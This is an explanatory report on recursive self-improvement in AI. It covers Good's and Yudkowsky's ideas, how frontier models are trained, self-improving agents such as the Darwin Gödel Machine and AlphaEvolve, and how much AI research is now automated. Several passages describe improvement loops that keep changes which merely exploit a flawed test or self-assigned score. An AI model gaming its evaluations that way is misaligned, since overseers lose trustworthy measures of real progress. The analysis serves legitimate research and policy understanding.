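# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it would require, and whether automated code deployment brings it near

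## What is recursive self-improvement, and what exactly would be improved?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce more capable AI systems, which then carry out the next round. It differs from ordinary technical progress because what each round produces does the work of the next. For most of its history, the idea appeared mainly in essays about a distant future. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the loop is now plausible because the best current systems can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches, and that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

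### From Good's argument to "seed AI"

The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. His full sentence about the last invention, quoted in a book excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate, includes a condition that shorter quotations omit: the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

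The first step of this argument is true by definition, since a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines. The second step, that an explosion follows, also requires that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes three times as much work. Each round then takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can prevent the explosion.

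Thirty-five years after Good, the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into something like an engineering plan. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a system that would improve itself until it could decide for itself what to do next. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. The origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is uncertain, but Cunningham and colleagues think it plausibly began with Yudkowsky around 2001.

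According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky also required RSI to increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself does not qualify, because being good at chess does not help it write chess programs. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly distinguishes optimising within one task, lasting improvement of a system, and RSI proper.

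### Why the loop now runs through a successor

In the seed-AI picture, a machine's intelligence is in its source code, which the machine can read and rewrite. The purest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Today's leading systems are instead large neural networks, run by fairly short code. What a model can do depends on its weights, the enormous set of numbers inside the network, which are set through training rather than written by programmers. A model that searched its own source code for flaws in its reasoning would therefore find very little to fix.

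The usual way to get a much better model is to train a new one. The model that does the work stays unchanged and produces a successor with different weights, which can then help build the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this loop as a process in technological development, possibly spread over AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and warns against equating it with one AI rewriting itself. The word "self" is therefore a little misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI contributes to the process that makes AI.

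### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own progress toward RSI in *When AI builds itself*. It divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

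Much of the research comes before the main training run. A full-size run costs too much for trial and error, so researchers first test ideas on small models, such as a new arrangement of the network, a different mix of data, or a better way of adjusting the weights. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments. Some ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one, and researchers may discover this only after paying for the bigger test.

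Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data, mostly text and computer code, and filter out duplicates and junk. Then, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of fragments, typically for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but has not been trained to be useful.

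Reinforcement learning then trains the model to carry out tasks. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a simple program, another AI model or a model trained on people's ratings. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Next, staff evaluate what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and decide whether to send it back for more training, though in practice evaluation runs alongside all the other stages. Finally, the company releases the model, often to its own employees first. The internal release matters most for a self-improvement loop, because the model can start helping to build its successor before the public has access to it.

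Better methods at any of these stages raise what economists of AI call algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one simple measure, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, and until recently people did nearly all of the work behind this progress.

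### Scaffold, training process, weights

An AI system assigned to improve AI could change the scaffold around a model, its training process and data, or the weights themselves. Much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement comes from readers mistaking the easiest of these changes for the hardest.

The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that let a model act as an agent, including the instructions it works from, the routine that runs its commands, and the notes it keeps between sessions. To change it, a system needs only permission to edit some files, and the change takes effect at the next task. The gains can be large. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot ran on a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and could rewrite only the text that the model reads. Five improvement runs produced versions that passed 18 to 42 more of 99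 held-out test episodes than the starting version. The trade-press article *Beyond Superintelligence* reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that modify their own code, went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

But the underlying model has not changed. A better scaffold mostly brings out ability the model already had, so the gains should eventually run out, and some are specific to one model. The robot's improved text also reduced deliberation, but that effect disappeared with the one other model the researchers tried. Turing Post says that most of today's "self-improving" agents work at this level, improving their prompts, tools, memory and code, whereas true RSI would improve the process that builds models.

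Changing the training process takes much more access. The system must be able to edit the training code or data and start jobs on a computing cluster. A better training method does nothing for existing models, so the benefit arrives only with the next model, which takes minutes to train if it is a toy and weeks or months if it is a frontier model. The training process is the central target because the present model sets no obvious limit on the gain, and a successor can be better at everything, including research.

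*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, an agent edits a training script, trains a tiny model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if a validation score improves. The agent kept 20 of roughly 700 edits, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. About eight successive cuts of that size would equal an average year of progress, given the 700-fold improvement since 2019. An 11% cut is not negligible for 20 edits to one script, but the easy edits come first. The improvements also held on a model twice as deep, though that is still far below the scale of a frontier run.

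In theory, editing the weights directly would be the fastest way to change a model deeply, because new values take effect as soon as a server loads them. The system would need read and write access to the weight files, which developers guard closely because anyone who copies them has the model. But nobody knows which weights to change, or by how much, to make a model a better researcher. Training is the only general method for finding good values, so for now a system with access to its own weights would mostly train itself further, which requires data, compute and a reliable score. A short training run can improve a particular skill within hours or days. How much direct editing could add beyond that is unknown.

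### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Even when people agree on what would be improved, they use "RSI" for quite different things. The mildest is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems take over AI research and engineering tasks from people, either in part or, with full automation, completely. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. An intelligence explosion usually means a very rapid, compounding rise in capability, but Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly as capability that goes to infinity in finite time. This would happen if, for example, the first generation of AI took a year, each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, and each doubled capability, because an endless series of generations would then fit into four years. Physical limits would break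 the pattern at some point, possibly after a very steep climb.

By 2026 Anthropic had clearly automated part of its AI R&D but, according to the available estimates, had not reached self-sustaining acceleration. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether gains of this sort were large enough to sustain themselves. In their model, this would require a one-point rise on an index of AI capability to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The speed-ups that AI engineers report imply about 9%. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and think the productivity gain per point has been growing, so the estimate may soon be out of date.

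Full automation can happen without acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Acceleration can also happen without full automation, because its definition holds human labour constant instead of setting it to zero. A laboratory could meet that definition by speeding up year after year with the same thousand people choosing the research directions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the whole research operation instead of a single agent, makes the compatible point that feedback can be strong while people remain heavily involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

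Organisations define RSI differently. For Anthropic, it is an AI system that can fully autonomously design and develop its own successor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar definition. Its *Technical primer* uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work, and RSI for full automation, with no need for human intervention. Neither definition sets a minimum speed, so a system that took ten years to build each slightly better successor, with no human help, would satisfy both. Cunningham and colleagues care about speed, and they avoid using RSI as a measure of anything, partly because its loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, fits almost every technology in history.

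The term is also commonly used more loosely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* applies it to a system that can improve its own architecture, training process or code and then use the improved version to make further improvements. The institute holds that this property is already emerging inside frontier companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes leading companies as using their own systems to speed up research, with each generation contributing to the next. Someone who calls that RSI will say that it has begun. Anthropic, looking at much the same facts, says "We are not there yet", but the two may differ only in how they define the term.

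### A five-level scale

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They hope RSI can help with the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The roadmap grades AI systems by how much control they have over improvement, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it also chooses what the model should learn next and how the model should adapt once it is in use. At Level 5, it can change the process by which it improves.

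The researchers sorted 491 existing papers onto this scale and put 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. These figures classify research papers rather than count working loops, and sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. Under the roadmap, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases at Level 5.

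The scale leaves out the speed and cost of the work, which AI companies' safety policies try to capture. The Rundown AI describes OpenAI's "Critical" threshold as fully automated AI research, one indicator of which is sustained improvement across model generations in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is fully automating, at roughly comparable cost, a Google team that works on AI capabilities. Anthropic's involves replacing its entire research workforce at competitive cost, or a sharp acceleration through automated research. A small scaffold experiment could reach Level 5 on the Chinese scale while falling far short of all three companies' thresholds.

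A level number also means little without the name of its scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, places its own loop on the first three Chinese levels and does not claim the fifth. The robot study with the frozen model uses a different scale, by Zhou and colleagues, which runs from L0 to L5. L5 requires recursive gains that an independent evaluator has verified. On that scale, the robot improved across tasks (L3). It also made one change to its own method of improving (L4), but the advantage of that change was unclear over repeated runs. It did not show L5.

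### What a closed loop needs

Whichever label one prefers, a loop in which each round's product does the next round's work depends on five things at once:

1. Ability. The system has to manage the whole cycle, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) breaks down into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and incorporating it. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, while large gaps persist in its judgement about which goals to choose.

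2. Access. It needs permission, or some other means, to edit training code and data, start training runs and put the resulting model to work. If a person has to approve any of these steps, that step is a human gate.

3. Resources. Experiments, training and the running of the AI researchers themselves all use compute, and training also uses data. Cunningham and colleagues treat each of these as a possible bottleneck. Anthropic expects that once AI did all the work, compute, together with the speed at which AI systems found efficiencies, would set the pace.

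4. A trustworthy measure of improvement. The loop keeps whatever scores better, so if the score is wrong it will keep changes that only exploit the test. Software offers fast feedback, which is why the Chinese researchers see coding as the clearest route to RSI. There is no comparably quick test of whether a model has become a better AI researcher.

5. Gains that carry over. An improvement has to survive testing, review and integration and reach the successor, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows that only part of the potential gain may do so. The surviving fraction is the loop's operational closure. What survives must also make the successor better at research, and as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a change to one component does not necessarily do that.

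## Have AI systems already improved themselves in a loop?

AI systems have already improved themselves in a loop, but only on a small scale. Since 2025, researchers have built programs that rewrite their own code, test the new version and use it to write the next one. Google has also used code that its AI models wrote to speed up the training of those same models. So far, each system has improved only part of itself. People chose the test for what counted as an improvement, and in most cases the underlying model did not change.

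### The Gödel machine

The best-known early design has no test scores, because nobody has built a full version. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms (statements it takes as true) about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works like this:

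1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to derive from the axioms that running this candidate now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. If not, the search continues.

In step 2's comparison, "searching on" includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so a proof means that changing now beats waiting. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each rewrite is the best available, given the utility function and consistent axioms. Unlike a program that accepts any small gain, this machine cannot get stuck on a mediocre design.

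The same demand for proof makes the machine impractical. Some rewrites are easy to justify. For instance, if a change doubles the speed of a routine with negligible drawbacks, the machine can prove that it helps without calculating exact utilities. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power may have to skip some improvements. A physical machine must also skip any improvement whose proof needs more time or memory than it has.

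For today's AI, the bigger difficulty is probably the axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent even though it sounds certain to help. The effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained. No known axioms are enough to prove whether the tool will help, so someone has to try it.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

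The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial. Each agent in it is a body of code around a language model, so improving an agent is itself a coding task. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and then repeated four steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Turn the logs of the parent's benchmark runs into a proposal for one new feature, using a fixed routine.
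3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the system build on changes that lower the score at first, and the line of descent that led to the best agent included two such drops. When the researchers kept only the latest version instead, a single bad edit made later improvements harder. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never improved. Gains came early and then tapered off. This comparison is the evidence that the recursion mattered, beyond the effect of trying many edits.

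One such run produced the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. Much of the remaining improvement seems to carry over to other benchmarks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With that agent's scaffold, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% with the original scaffold.

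The changes were sensible engineering that let the agent view files by line, replace exact strings, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. After a run of about two weeks, it roughly matched the best verified open-source human-designed agent, though not the best proprietary ones. The model, the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parent agents and the routine that proposed features stayed fixed.

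Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed the fixed routine by putting the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one editable program, so the system could also rewrite how it improves.

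On coding, this brought no advantage. The new system went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to its predecessor's. The researchers expected more from other kinds of work, because getting better at reviewing papers, say, does not make an agent better at editing code. They tried two such tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on held-out tasks over five runs:

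| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to use that format. The lead over the hand-adapted version is also small enough to be due to chance.

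In a more telling experiment, the researchers took improvers that had evolved on those two tasks, froze them, and had them build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver typically produced no improvement in 50 attempts, while the evolved ones produced large gains. They had acquired features useful for almost any task, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that progress sped up by itself. The researchers still fixed the model, the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed how parents were chosen.

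### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training runs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. An engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve then draws a program from its database, along with some earlier ones as examples. A Gemini model proposes an edit, the scoring function runs the edited program, and the result goes back into the database with its score. A fast model proposes most of the edits, and a stronger one occasionally proposes better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs, while FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, used millions.

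Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its work on Google's own systems is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, it sped up the training of the models it runs on. Another of its programs, which schedules work in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

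A 1% saving is small, equal to four days of algorithmic progress at the field's average pace since GPT-2. It also doesn't make the next Gemini better at finding savings, except by freeing some compute for other work. The effect on people's time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, work that had previously taken people months. Google has also offered it to cloud customers, first in a preview (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and, since July 2026, as a generally available product. The payments company Klarna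 used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, perhaps because Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Google's. The May update included no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback has become stronger.

### Models that train on their own output

Other loops change the model's weights. Many build on STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems with known answers. To avoid training on wrong answers, a program keeps only the attempts that reach the correct one. Training on those attempts produces the next model, which repeats the process.

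Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, grade their own responses and then train on those grades, so in principle they get better at both writing and judging with each round. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in their July survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive.

Self-adapting models keep changing their weights while in use. In one 2026 method, the model builds a small training exercise from the question it receives and trains on that exercise before answering. Another method adds a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience from the model's working context into its weights.

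A different approach from 2026, on-policy self-distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without it. Dozens of papers on this appeared within months. Self-play methods also have the model write the problems. In R-Zero (2025), one copy generates problems near the limit of what another can solve, and both improve without human-written tasks. By 2026 researchers had extended the idea to agents that use tools.

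The most complete example in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training process for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks, it completed four rounds of proposing changes to the data and training recipe, launching the runs, and using the evaluations to select what to keep. Nobody intervened during those rounds, though people had set the objective and the range of options. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. AI agents also do this kind of research inside companies.

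### Where most of the research falls

Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on two axes. The first is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in use, including its scaffold (393 papers)
- the model, through training (340)
- the evaluator that decides what counts as better (318)
- the research process itself (139)

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic score may drive the loop while people audit the results and control deployment, or there may be no human review. Most of the work uses an automatic score with people auditing.

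They mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI. A bounded system improves against a fixed external standard, while an open-ended one has no such standard and also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. By this definition, even Hyperagents would probably count as bounded, because fixed benchmarks still measure the results even though it rewrites its own machinery. The Chinese roadmap's top level does not require a system to change its evaluator, which may be why 29 papers reached it.

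The counts are rough. The survey's search terms partly determined the proportions, one person classified the papers, and around 54 of them were off topic. AI companies also keep much of their most advanced work private, so the survey is a better guide to public research than to what the leading laboratories can do.

### Why the loops level off

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers an agent in a closed system, where nothing new comes in from outside. He argues that it can master any skill if it meets three conditions:

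1. Its feedback is informative enough and matches the real goal.
2. Its experience or data is broad enough.
3. It has enough capacity and resources.

This argument is theoretical, and the working systems are not fully closed, since people supply at least their tests or starting models. Still, each common failure violates one of the conditions.

A flawed evaluator can undermine an improvement loop. Even a test with no loopholes contains some error, and a loop that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scorers will tend to select for lucky errors as well as real quality. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A large run tried about 2,500 designs. Results on held-out data usually lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, and the researchers had to work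 out why before running it again. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions.

The problem is worse when a model grades itself, because the judge has the same blind spots as the writer. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about. They rank evaluators by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, then software tests, then AI judges, and a model's own confidence at the bottom. The systems with the strongest results, including AlphaEvolve, use the top two kinds. This is their impression of the literature rather than a measurement, but one experiment they describe supports it. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds,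 and the amount of substantive change fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again.

One response is to improve the evaluator too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves agents and their evaluators together, though nobody knows whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to whatever judges the evaluators. A result from A-Evolve-Training is somewhat encouraging. Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target did not improve, and it began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. But it could detect the mismatch only because it had an external target to compare with. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) quotes Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, as saying that verification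 is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems.

Loss of variety breaks the second condition. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's training texts shows some rare pattern. If the model writes a thousand new texts at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows it, and a successor that trains only on those texts may never learn it. Over many generations the rare cases disappear, an effect known as model collapse. Similarly, in self-play, the copy that invents problems settles on a narrow range that reliably earns rewards. Mixing in fresh outside data helps, and practical systems can usually do so. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, and that nobody has established how little outside data is enough to prevent this.

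A frozen model does not meet the third condition, which Schaul assumes is satisfied so that he can concentrate on the other two. A better scaffold can improve a fixed model's results only up to a limit, and further gains require much more computation. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computation on a fixed model, in which the largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, for about 20 times the compute. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training script and update the model, which they had left out because of the cost. That would allow further improvement, but it would also expose the loop to the problems of training on its own data and rewards.

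One result in the survey does not fit Schaul's scheme neatly. Lin trained models to write code over a series of runs, with a reward based on a real pass-or-fail check. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and the standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier self did not prevent the collapse. Accurate feedback was not enough because the training process itself was unstable.

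## Which steps of building a frontier model can AI do now?

AI can now do most of the work of writing code and running experiments for a frontier model, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. How well AI does at the steps in between depends largely on whether a program can score the work. People supplied such a score for most of the self-improving systems built so far, but much of the research behind a frontier model has none.

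Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks involved in that research, grouped them into six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. Broadly, a researcher chooses a problem, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs and repairs the experiment, interprets the result and decides what to do next.

### Choosing a problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still have to define those tasks, and OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

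METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has come nearest to testing this step. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

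A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a grader. It has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. It may take months to discover that a direction was bad, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was at fault.

### Proposing an idea

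AI does much better once it has a problem and a way to score attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points on some test, a method that reached 75 points would have recovered three-quarters of the gap.

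Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings, and designed every experiment themselves.

The result is impressive, but the comparison is uneven. Two people working a normal week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic co-founder Clark writes in his essay *Automating AI Research* that people also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that a researcher gave the agents a direction to start from. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is the most serious caveat for recursive self-improvement, because a gain that fails at full scale cannot improve the successor model.

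When a task has no score to improve, it is harder to tell whether an idea was good. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and a few were accepted. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

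Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a more demanding task, which was to answer the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate computing credits for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

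The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests, and had little to replace them with. One grader noticed that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one.

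Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Some of the core researchers, as they point out, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, when they reran one question with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, it failed in much the same ways.

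How much this weakness in open-ended work matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that the rest of the time researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could drive a good deal of progress without inventing much. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

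### Writing the code

Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Clark reports that the best model in late 2023 solved about 2% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and that Claude Mythos Preview has since reached 93.9%. That is close to the highest score the test can usefully measure.

Because everyday work is messier than a benchmark, Anthropic also has a Claude model judge real coding sessions. A session counts as a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI judge from the same company is not ideal, but Anthropic staff have also been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often. Many of them think its code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, is now about as good.

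AI agents still struggle with some kinds of code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November on its own agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

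### Running and repairing the experiment

AI experiments often fail for mundane reasons, such as a missing folder or a wrong setting. Before the two-paper experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold.

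Anthropic reports a similar example from its own work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days.

*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. People direct the experiments, and AI systems run them and correct much of their own work. In July, OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI has an interest in promoting these accounts, and they don't include a failure rate, but they fit what outside researchers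 have seen agents do on a smaller scale. Anthropic estimates that AI leads about 26% of the company's R&D work and collaborates on 90%.

The clearest measurements come from tasks in which an agent runs an experiment over and over to improve a number. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark lists the average speed-ups:

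| Model | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

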